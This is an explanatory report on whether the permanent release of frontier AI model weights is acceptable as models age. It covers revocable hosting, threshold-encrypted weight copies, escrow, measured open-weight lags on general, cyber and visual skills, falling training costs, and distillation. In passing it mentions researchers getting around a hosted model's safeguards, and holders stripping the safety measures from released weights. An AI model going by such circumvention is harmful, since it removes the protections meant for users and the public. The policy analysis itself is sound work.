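# Does the rapid ageing of frontier AI models make the permanent release of their weights acceptable?

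## Why can released weights not be taken back, and how could ageing make up for it?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. Its developer sets them through training, in which a large cluster of computers works through enormous amounts of text and gradually adjusts the numbers until the model gives useful answers. Training is expensive for frontier models, the most capable in existence at a given date. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by an international group of scientists, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars.

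All that spending produces something small enough to carry away. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approval-based regulation of frontier AI, describes the weights as essentially a single computer file, and obtaining it as functionally the same as training the model oneself. The holder still needs hardware to run it, which for the largest models means a good number of specialised chips, but a state can usually find these. Governments and researchers disagree over when, if ever, a developer should give such a file to someone else, because nobody can take it back afterwards.

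### Hosting a model and holding its weights

Most people use AI models that somebody else hosts. The developer keeps the model file, and its machines answer requests that users send over the internet. Businesses send theirs through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program call another. The developer therefore sees every request, can filter or refuse some of them, and can fix a fault for all users at once. It can also end someone's use of the model after granting access, a power called revocability.

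A case from June 2026 shows how far that power reaches. On 9 June the American developer Anthropic released two versions of one model, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, for a small group of organisations working on cyberdefence. Three days later the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either version, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both off for everybody. The cut-off also affected the EU's cybersecurity agency and NATO, which, according to Andersson Lipcsey (2026), had gained entry to Anthropic's cyberdefence programme on 2 June, ten days before the Commerce Department's order.

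The order had followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic then trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When access returned on 1 July, every user of the hosted model got the filter, whether they wanted it or not. If the EU agency had held a copy of the weights on its own servers, the order could not have switched off that copy, and the filter would not have reached it.

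Released weights cannot be taken back because they are files that anyone who has them can copy perfectly, without leaving a mark on the original. Someone who runs a model from their own disk doesn't need a connection to the developer, so the developer cannot cut off access. Nor can an inspector verify a promise to delete the file, since they can confirm that one disk is empty but not that no other copy exists. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) notes that holders can copy, modify, independently host or pass on the model out of the developer's sight. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, adds that holders can easily remove the safety measures, and that later improvements may give a model abilities that nobody saw in pre-release testing. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the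 scientists' survey, observes that once weights are available for public download, nobody can carry out a "wholesale rollback" of the copies.

Even a restricted release tends to become a public one. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to academic researchers and others it approved case by case. *Democratising AI* (2023) records that someone leaked them within a week, after which anyone could download them from a file-sharing network. A state that received weights under a treaty would presumably guard them better than a few hundred researchers did, but the provider would have to rely on the state to keep guarding them for ever.

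### Why a state might insist on permanence

Several proposals for international control of AI ask some states to limit their own development and offer them access in return. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict the scale of AI training while preserving access to current, safe applications. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a joint project among democracies to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work. Countries outside the project that stop training frontier models would receive cheap but restricted API access, a share of the equity and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

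Access through an API can be revoked. The events of June 2026 are an awkward precedent for a state weighing the offer, because the company's government, rather than the company, chose to stop the service. Few states have much to fall back on. *Blueprint for multinational AI development* (2025) estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%, and concludes that states without frontier models of their own must choose between dependency and weakness. *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, an analysis from Stanford, expects countries to hedge by combining assured access to foreign models with domestic capacity they can use if that access is cut off. A treaty that limits domestic development takes away part of that hedge. A state that signs it therefore has good reason to ask for access that no later government can end, and only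 a copy of the weights fully meets that request.

### Locks with several keys

One proposed compromise is to prepare a copy of the weights but keep it locked using threshold decryption. The provider encrypts the copy and divides the power to unlock it among several parties, so that no single party can unlock it alone or stop the others from doing so.

A provider can split the key to its weights among five holders so that any three can rebuild it. The holders could be the provider itself, the state that wants assured access, and three neutral states. The provider encrypts the weights with an ordinary secret key *k*, which is a number. It then picks two random numbers *a* and *b* and forms the curve *f(x) = k + ax + bx²*. The first holder receives *f(1)*, the second *f(2)*, and so on up to *f(5)*. Three points determine the curve, so any three holders can reconstruct it and find the key, *f(0)*.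 Two holders who pool their shares learn nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a curve that passes through both their points. The arithmetic uses a finite set of numbers, which makes this secrecy exact. Adi Shamir published the method in 1979, and in later systems such as *CryptGPU* (2021), any set of shares at or above the threshold is likewise enough to rebuild the secret.

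In the example, the provider cannot block an unlocking by itself, since four other holders remain, and the receiving state cannot force one without persuading two others. The receiving state can keep the encrypted file on its own servers, but cannot use it without the key. In more elaborate versions, the holders never assemble the key. Each computes a partial decryption, and three of these together yield the file.

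However the holders decrypt the file, the result is the ordinary, readable weights. They can then destroy their shares, change the threshold or encrypt the file again, but none of this affects the readable copy. Threshold decryption therefore controls who decides on the release and when, but not what happens afterwards.

Engineers have designed ways to let a state use a model without giving it weights it can copy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes weights that only certain chips can decrypt, using a private key sealed inside the chip. The state could keep these chips at home, but the paper warns that without substantial hardening the method would probably fail against a physical attack that extracts the key, and a state with the chips in its own buildings has all the time it needs to try one. The paper also describes a split model, in which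 two data centres each hold part of the weights, so that neither can run the model alone. *CryptGPU* goes further and has three parties compute a model's answers jointly, while the model stays hidden from each of them as long as most of them follow the rules. But a split model stops when one of the two data centres stops cooperating, which is what the receiving state fears. So far, no arrangement seems to offer both access that nobody can cut off and weights that nobody can copy.

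### What others have proposed

Forethought's plan comes closest to the locked copy. Each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights, and decrypting them would take the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine named in its draft treaty. This is meant to guard against defection by the United States, for instance an American seizure of the data centres once the project has succeeded. On paper, the United States could veto any release of the weights, because it would hold 52% of the votes and a release needs two-thirds, but six of the other eight founders could in principle decrypt the weights without it. A comment under *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance*, a forum post on the satellite consortium that also inspired Forethought, suggests handing out encrypted chunks of weights to slow the spread of the technology among members instead.

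The closest legal parallel is escrow, in which an independent third party holds an asset for the sides to a bargain. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. One of their more speculative options is that the United States deposit money, other assets or computing power abroad, and forfeit the deposit if it breaks its word. They note that it is unclear when the depositor should get the assets back, how large a deposit would deter a country that AI had made enormously rich, and whether that country could seize the deposit. They favour depositing chips in a foreign jurisdiction, because the United States could keep using them remotely while they served as collateral.

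Weights are not on their list, though they would be suitable in some respects. A provider that deposits a copy keeps its own, so the deposit can last indefinitely. Stealing the copy back would achieve nothing if the other parties had duplicates. The hard part is keeping the deposit large enough, because weights lose value over time and the provider would have to keep adding newer ones.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) draws on the institutions that govern nuclear energy to outline an American-led project with allies. It compares giving partners API access with transferring readable weights to licensed entities on their territory. The nuclear parallel is weaker for weights than for computer chips, which are scarce and easy to count. A reactor's operator has to keep coming back for fuel, whereas a model keeps running equally well without resupply.

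### The argument from ageing

That last fact cuts both ways. The file does not wear out, but the models around it improve, and a file that was extraordinary on the day of its making may be ordinary two years on. This suggests a way for a provider to live with permanence:

1. Handing over weights for good costs the provider something only while the weights confer an advantage on those who have them over those who do not.
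2. That advantage shrinks as the frontier moves, because newer models do more and cheaper models do the same.
3. The provider chooses the release delay, the time between first deploying a model and handing over its weights, and can wait until the advantage is small.
4. The permanent release of old weights is therefore tolerable.

No published work seems to state this argument in full. The closest is one sentence in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), in a discussion of a joint international laboratory for AI. It considers having licensed entities hold the weights under very strong security, and adds that the laboratory could publish them if the risks looked low enough, "perhaps after a model has been surpassed by more capable ones". That sentence makes publication depend on risk and does not mention the assurance that a state might want in exchange for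 restraint. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026), which models the costs and benefits of keeping weights closed, supplies part of the second premise. It argues that the Chinese company DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 made several kinds of actor more likely to obtain an adequate substitute for American models, and shortened any advantage that the United States could gain by withholding its own weights.

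These two works describe different kinds of ageing. A provider's own newer model may overtake the old one, in which case the receiving state gets a model it could not otherwise have had but still trails the provider. Or an outsider may publish an equally good model, in which case the old weights add little to what the state could download anyway. How long either takes has to be measured. The third premise also assumes that the provider controls the timing, which is false if a thief steals the weights first or if three of the five key-holders release them early.

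### Relative advantage and absolute hazard

"Advantage" in the first premise means relative advantage: what a model lets its holder do that rivals without it cannot. Suppose, for illustration, that this advantage halves every six months. Although access lasts for ever, the provider's total loss is finite, because the loss in each half-year is half that of the one before. The total future loss from a release after a delay of *D* months is proportional to 2 to the power of −*D*/6. Waiting is therefore effective against losses of this kind. A two-year delay reduces them to one-sixteenth of what they would be with immediate release.

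Absolute hazard, the harm that a model can help to cause whatever other models exist, does not shrink as the model ages. If a set of weights can guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus, it can do so just as well after a better model appears. If the expected harm is the same every year, delaying release by two years avoids two years of harm but does not reduce the harm in the years after release. This is why *Superintelligence Strategy* calls it irresponsible to release the weights of any model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, and makes no allowance for the model's age. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is similarly careful, saying that the benefits of open weights may outweigh the added risk for models that are not capable enough to be dangerous.

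Marginal risk is the harm that a release adds beyond what is already possible. The 2025 edition of the scientists' report found a broad consensus that open models should be judged by this measure, in comparison with closed models and existing technology. Marginal risk can be small even when absolute hazard is not. Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy* reports that the model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, and that other open-weight models, including DeepSeek's R1-0528, did about as well. The release therefore added little for someone seeking that kind of help, because they could already download comparable models.

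Marginal risk falls as models age, but only when newer models are real substitutes for someone who wants to do harm. A more capable closed model may not be a substitute if its developer filters dangerous requests, because anyone whose requests are blocked still gains from the older model's weights.

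## How long does a leading model stay ahead of models anyone can download?

The argument from ageing depends on the open-weight lag, which is how many months pass before anyone can download a model as capable as a given closed one. Several groups have measured this lag, and most figures for 2026 fall between two and seven months. The result depends heavily on which skill a group tests and how it decides that two models are equal.

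### Computing the lag

*How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), a web page that tracks 324 open models, calculates how far an open model trails closed ones as gap = *D* − *T*. *D* is the date the open model's weights were released, and *T* is the earliest date on which any closed model reached the same score or a higher one on the same test.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this method to releases from May 2024 to December 2026. He used the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which puts older and newer models on a common scale. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot published on 4 November 2026, scores 337. The first publicly available closed model to reach that level was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days.

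By 3 December the same calculation gave 93 days, because 29 more days had passed and no better open model had appeared. The lag grows by a day every day, then drops when someone publishes a stronger open model, so an estimate taken on release days will be lower than an average over all days.

Other open models in Raschka's series were further behind at release. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days and Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 95 days. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind when its weights came out on 1 December, so the leading Chinese and American open models were about three months apart.

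The 64-day lag is a past measurement, so Kimi K3.1 Pro may not match today's best closed model in 64 days. On 3 December that model was Claude Fable 5.2, with a score of 368, and no open model had come near it. Nobody can compute the lag for Fable 5.2 until an open model catches up. A provider that promises to release weights at a future date needs to know how long catching up will take, and past lags are only a guide.

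### Epoch AI's averages

The longest series comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. It combines results from many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In October 2025 it compared the best open and closed models at each level of the index since January 2023. On average the open models trailed by 3.5 months, though the true figure could plausibly lie anywhere between 1.1 and 5.3 months (the 90% confidence interval). The institute rounded the average to three months in its headline. The average gap in score was 7 points, with an interval of 0 to 14.

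Because the scores are noisy, Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the difference between their scores was not statistically significant. For instance, DeepSeek-V2 scored 125 against 126 for OpenAI's GPT-4, and counted as catching up with it after about 14 months. A lag of that length was not unusual then, and in 2024 Epoch AI still estimated the lag at about a year. But for about seven weeks in the summer of 2024, Llama 3.1 405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini.

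Epoch AI repeated the exercise in May 2026 with a different method. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model available and looked for the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. It resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated every model's score each time, and treated the two models as level if the open one scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag was four months, but it would have been six if the open model had needed an outright higher score.

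This rule can change whether a model counts as having caught up. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, from 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which is five months older, scores 153.5. Kimi has not caught up with Gemini under the strict rule, but it has under the generous rule if it outscores Gemini in at least one resampling in twenty. Each model's uncertainty range is about ten points wide, so neither reading is clearly wrong.

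The gap averaged 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI likens this to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At the pace of the leading closed models, 8 points therefore represents more than four months of progress, and the strict figure of six months seems closer to what most people would mean by catching up.

The evidence that the lag grew from three months to four is weak. The two studies used different procedures, and the later figure falls well within the earlier study's uncertainty interval.

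### Cyber and visual skills

Averages across many benchmarks can hide slower progress in particular skills. Hacking matters most here because it is one of the abilities that make governments nervous about releasing weights. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, published its first analysis of the question. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, four to seven months behind. In internal tests of models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

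The range comes from two kinds of test. The first consists of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher, with five attempts at each. At every level of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

In the other test, a model must carry out a 32-step attack on its own in a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has far fewer simulated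 networks than short tasks, and because a stall may reflect trouble with long plans rather than a lack of hacking skill. Still, long attacks are closer to what a serious attacker would want from a model.

Other groups have reached similar figures. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also put the model's cyber skills level with those of Opus 4.6, a model four months older. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research measured how long a hacking task models can complete and found open models about 5.7 months behind.

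The most recent cyber estimate, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (16 October 2026), found that GLM-5.3, then the best open model on Epoch AI's cyber index, matched the score the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch built the index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model constructs exploits, which are working attacks that use a software flaw.

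That emphasis probably lengthens the lag, because GLM-5.3 seems to be much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. According to CNA's *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on a test of finding and confirming flaws, against 83.8% for Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5, which is only about two months older. On a test of building exploits, it reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5. In six hours GLM-5.3 completed 130 attack-development tasks and Mythos 5 completed 247. Z.ai's numbers have not been independently verified, but a company has little reason to exaggerate its own shortfall. An open model can therefore match a restricted one within about two months at finding flaws while still trailing it at exploiting them.

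The lag in visual reasoning is also at the long end. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a dated list of the institute's work on the subject, summarises a September 2026 test in which models examined 60 photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly. Closed models improved from 28% to 80% in ten months, and open models trailed them by about seven months. That lag is a rough estimate because the photographs cover only three pieces of furniture. ITHome's *让 AI 学会“挑刺”*, a Chinese news report on the test, adds that the best open model, Kimi K3, was only about 4.4 months behind on general ability. Two other strong open models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3, could not be tested because they do not accept images.

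### How long a model keeps the top place

A closed model usually loses the lead to another closed model long before an open one matches it. The scores and release dates in Epoch AI's table of May 2026 make it possible to work out how long each leader lasted:

| Model | Took the top place | ECI score | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 153.5 | 23 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 154.2 | 56 |
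| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 February 2026 | 155.9 | 14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February 2026 | 156.6 | 14 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 March 2026 | 157.7 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April 2026 | 159.4 | still first on 28 May |

In these months, every model that lost the lead had held it for less than two months. The exact day counts mean little, because the leaders were often less than a point apart and each score is uncertain by several points either way. A model that appeared to lead for 14 days could easily have been tied with another.

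Leading models stayed at the top for longer a few years ago. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, holds the record, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Claude 3 Opus came out almost a year later and was less than one point better on the scores that Epoch AI published in October 2025.

Faster releases account for much of the change. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic between them have recently released a model every 51 days on average, compared with every 213 days in the period that began with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

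A newer closed model overtakes a leader within weeks, but a downloadable model as capable as that leader takes months to appear.

### Why the estimates disagree

GLM-5.2 is a useful case, because several groups tested it within weeks of its release on 16 June 2026. They used different tests and arrived at lags that differ by a factor of two:

| Who measured it, and on what | Closed model it matched | Lag |
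|---|---|---|
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, general index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI, cyber | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| AISI, short cyber tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Cloutier and colleagues, agentic tasks | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

One reason is saturation. Once most good models answer nearly every question on a test correctly, their scores no longer show which is stronger, and an open model appears to have caught up. When CAISI tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9%, although Opus 4.8 is newer and generally stronger than the models GLM-5.2 matches in the table. On three sets of competition mathematics for school students, all the models scored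 95% or more.

Cloutier and colleagues try to avoid this problem by dividing the history of language models into three eras and choosing tests that were hard in each. They compared open models with OpenAI's o1-preview, which opened the era of reasoning models in September 2024, and found that DeepSeek needed 8.5 months and an updated version of R1 to match it. Raschka's 130 days for the original R1 also start on the day o1-preview came out. So two careful analyses differ by a factor of two on how long open models took to match the same closed model, mainly because they used different tests.

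Cloutier and colleagues also claim that the time open models need to catch up with the first closed model of an era has halved with each era. In the current era, which they date from Opus 4.5, Kimi K2.6 caught up in 4.8 months. Three eras are too few to establish a general pattern, and they call the choice of models subjective. GPT-5.2, a closed model from the start of the same era that scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests, stayed ahead of open models for six months.

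Estimates also differ depending on whether the tests are public or private. Developers can raise a model's score on a public test by training on its questions, or on very similar tasks, without improving the model much in general. Epoch AI observes that open models tend to do worse than closed models on private benchmarks, and suggests that developers of open models may optimise harder for public ones. It warns that its four-month estimate of the gap may therefore be too low.

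CAISI's coding results show the same pattern. On SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software problems, GLM-5.2 scored 75.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 81.0%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite a program in another language, they scored 41.7% and 78.0%. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 for coding, but on PortBench it was significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. The gap may be wider on PortBench partly because a harder test leaves more room between models. Still, Z.ai's claim implied that the lag in coding was about two months, when it was more than four.

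The way evaluators run an open model can make it look worse than it is, which makes its lag behind closed models look longer. A closed model has one official service, whereas many companies host the same open weights, with different software, settings and levels of compression. To avoid this, CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers and checked that it could reproduce some of the results published by the developer, Z.ai. Even then, mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. AISI ran its open models through outside hosts without tuning them for its tests, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

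Secrecy about closed models, by contrast, makes their lead look shorter than it is. Every estimate counts from when the public, or at least a paying customer, can use a closed model, but its developer has had it for longer. According to Cloutier and colleagues, GPT-4 was released 218 days after OpenAI finished training it. They assume that Anthropic finished the model underlying Claude Fable 5 in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before Fable 5's public release in June. On that assumption, Amazon's Ergo trailed Fable 5 by about 289 days, or nine and a half months, rather than 175. Developers also keep some models for selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5, and Epoch AI leaves out any model without enough public results. The longer figure is more relevant to a rival government worried about what a provider can do today, and the shorter one to a government wondering when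 it can download what companies sell today.

An open model that equals a closed one on a test may still be less useful. Cloutier and colleagues report that Kimi K3 scores higher than Fable 5 on their own tests, yet they prefer Fable 5 for daily work, partly because of the software Anthropic has built around it. A state that holds only the weights would have to supply its own software.

### The range the evidence supports

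In late November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the gap between Chinese and Western models might reach nine months, up from the three to six months Mozilla had estimated in September. It attributed this to tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies and to new defences against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. In the same week, the main index of Artificial Analysis had Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47, a gap of 18 points. The corresponding gap in June, between Fable 5 and GLM-5.2, was 9 points.

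Raschka's figure of 93 days, from a few days later, covers the same Kimi model, and both figures can be right. The 93 days measure the delay in reaching Kimi's level, while the 18 points measure how far ahead the best closed model is now, so a sudden jump by the best closed model widens the gap in points without changing the delay. Artificial Analysis also changed its method between June and November, so the growth from 9 points to 18 partly reflects new tests. The nine months are a forecast of what restrictions on chips and distillation may do, and no release has yet confirmed it. It would gain support if Fable 5.2 were still unmatched in the summer of 2027.

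For general ability on public tests, the evidence supports a lag of about two to six months. Estimates near two or three months come from comparing scores on release day, and those near six come from strict matching or from CAISI's broader tests. For cyber skills, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate, and the upper half of that range is more likely for building exploits and for long attacks that a model must carry out alone. For visual reasoning, the best available figure is about seven months, based on one small test. For coding on unfamiliar problems, the lag is probably longer than public scores suggest, but CAISI's result for GLM-5.2 gives only a minimum.

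There is much less evidence for biology, where a permanent release may be most dangerous. CAISI asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions, but it measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber results.

A provider should also consider how much the lag varies around these averages. Among the 23 record-setting open models in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, it ranged from 2.2 to 9.8 months, and GPT-4 went unmatched for about 14 months on Epoch's index. Unusually strong models may take the longest to match, and two recent models raise that concern. AISI counts Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, among the largest jumps in cyber ability it has seen, and says its estimate of four to seven months does not predict how soon open models will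 repeat them. Epoch AI places Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber skills. If open models stayed at their usual distance behind the trend, they would need about a year to match it.

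## How fast does it get cheaper to build or run an equally capable model?

Old weights can lose value even if nobody publishes an equal model. A state with chips and engineers could train its own, and the cost of doing so falls every year. Having the old weights therefore saves the state less money over time.

Let *C(t)* be the cost of training an equal model *t* years after the original. If the cost falls by the same factor *g* every year, then

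*C(t) = C₀ / gᵗ*

where *C₀* is the cost of the original training run. For a model that cost $100 million, the three values of *g* below, all taken from published estimates, give very different results:

| *g* | Cost halves every | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7.6 months | $33 million | $11 million |
| 6 | 4.6 months | $17 million | $2.8 million |
| 16 | 3 months | $6.3 million | $0.39 million |

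An advantage that halves every six months, the illustration used earlier for the provider's losses, corresponds to *g* = 4.

The formula covers only the computing cost of the final training run. It leaves out salaries, failed experiments and the time needed to build a competent team, and there is no reason to expect these to fall as quickly. A state without experienced engineers would pay much more than *C(t)* to train an equal model, so the weights save it more than the table suggests. The formula matters mainly during the open-weight lag and for skills in which open models stay behind, since a state can download an equal model once somebody publishes one.

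When people say that AI is getting cheaper, they may mean the cost of training an equally capable model, the price of buying answers from a company that hosts one, or the cost of the hardware needed to run one. These fall at different speeds, and *C(t)* describes only the cost of training.

### Estimates of *g*

Researchers use "algorithmic progress" for the yearly fall in the computing needed to train a model to a given level. Most later work starts from the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They analysed about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using scores for how well each model predicted the next piece of text in Wikipedia articles and in an older standard collection. They started with a known scaling law, which describes how prediction errors fall as a model grows and reads more text. They then added a yearly multiplier that treats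 each newer model as if it were larger and had read more text than it really had, and chose the multiplier that best fitted the scores. They found that the computing needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. That makes *g* about 3, with a plausible range of 1.8 to 5.3.

Their estimate covers pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. It excludes what developers do afterwards, such as training a model to reason at length before it answers, which has become much more important since 2024. The estimate is therefore probably too low for today's models.

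Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used test scores that reflect both stages. They placed 179 models on a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, and assumed that

capability = *k* · log *F* + *b*

Here *F* is the computing used in training, *k* is how much capability rises with more computing, and *b* is the quality of the methods. Estimating *k* requires models that differ in size but share the same recipe. The estimate uses three such families, all generations of Meta's Llama with four models each, which gave an average *k* of 0.168. When *b* rises, a developer can reach the same capability with less computing. At the frontier, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which cut the computing needed by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

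The result depends on *k*, which is estimated from twelve models. Using the Llama 2 family alone gives a *k* of 4, and using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20. The full range runs from 1, which would mean no progress, to 50, which would cut the cost of the $100 million model to $2 million in a year. The central estimate rises to 9 when it is based on the models with the most efficient methods rather than the most capable models.

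The blog post *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates that seem to agree much better, with halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months. The first is for pre-training, the second is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the third comes from the cost of running models rather than training them. Because they don't all measure the same thing, their agreement is weak evidence that *g* is about 3 or 4.

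Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* is more open about the uncertainty, warning that relaxing some of the statistical assumptions could change certain estimates by almost a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. That would matter for replication, because developers trying to catch up can sometimes get good data from the leader's model.

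The formula's smooth curve is also a simplification. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes 72% of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale and at 2023 levels of computing, to the switch from an older network design, the LSTM, to the transformer that nearly all language models now use. A better balance between model size and amount of data accounts for most of the rest. Progress between these jumps was slow. A provider that bases a two-year delay on an average *g* could find that no jump happened in those two years.

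### Why catching up costs less than leading

These estimates mostly describe how fast leading developers' methods improve. What matters more for a permanent release is the cost for others to match a level that a leader has already reached, which may fall much faster. The highest estimates come from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) paper, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). It sorts models from 2023 to 2025 by their score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. For each level, it tracks the least computing anyone had used to train a model that good, and measures how fast this record fell. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by the author's judgement of which levels had the best data was nearly 60-fold.

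The median is the safer figure to plan with, because a few extreme values pull the average up. The post gives rates at individual levels ranging from about 2 to about 30,000 a year. Its author expected a factor of 20 for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen3-30B-A3B about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. The newer model scored higher, although Alibaba used roughly a tenth of the computing to train it. If the computing needed to train an equally capable model falls 60-fold a year, a tenfold saving should take about seven months.

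A follower pays less for several reasons. Once a leader reaches a new level of capability, everybody knows it can be done, and the methods often spread too. The follower can skip some of the leader's dead ends and train on text that the leader's model has written. The leader also often makes up for immature methods by using more computing. In MIRI's data, xAI's Grok 3 was the first model to reach one of the higher levels. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with roughly a tenth of the computing, by estimate. Methods don't improve tenfold in a week, so Grok 3 must have used far more computing than that level required.

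That example also shows a weakness in the method. If the first model used an unusually large amount of computing, every later one looks like progress. A commenter objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B, another model trained with a great deal of computing, accounted for the result. When the author reran the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44, the median stayed at 16, and the commenter withdrew the claim. A remaining objection is that newer models may owe part of their scores to training aimed at well-known tests.

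Reasoning models do some of their work when they answer rather than during training. The newer Qwen model cost about as much per token (the word fragment by which companies charge) as its larger predecessor, but it used many more tokens. It therefore cost more to run, which offset part of the saving on training.

Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released in September 2025. The author predicted that within a year someone would match the model's score on Artificial Analysis's index with about a twentieth as many operations. The commenter who had criticised the method predicted a thirteenth, so the two disagreed less than their argument suggested. Later changes to the index make the author's forecast hard to check.

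### Distillation

The most direct way for a trailing developer to benefit from a leading one is distillation, which means training a weaker model, the student, on the outputs of a stronger one, the teacher. In one version, the student learns to copy the probabilities that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Each example passes on a lot of information, but companies that host models usually restrict access to those probabilities. The other version needs only an ordinary account. The developer sends the teacher a large number of questions and trains the student on the answers. Step-by-step solutions to hard problems are especially useful, because they are expensive to commission from human experts.

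American developers allege that Chinese rivals distil their models without permission. In January 2025 OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that it had seen some evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, which its terms of service forbid. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. OpenAI and Anthropic compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders cannot examine the account records. Even if Anthropic's numbers are right, they do not measure how much of the Chinese models' ability came from Claude's answers.

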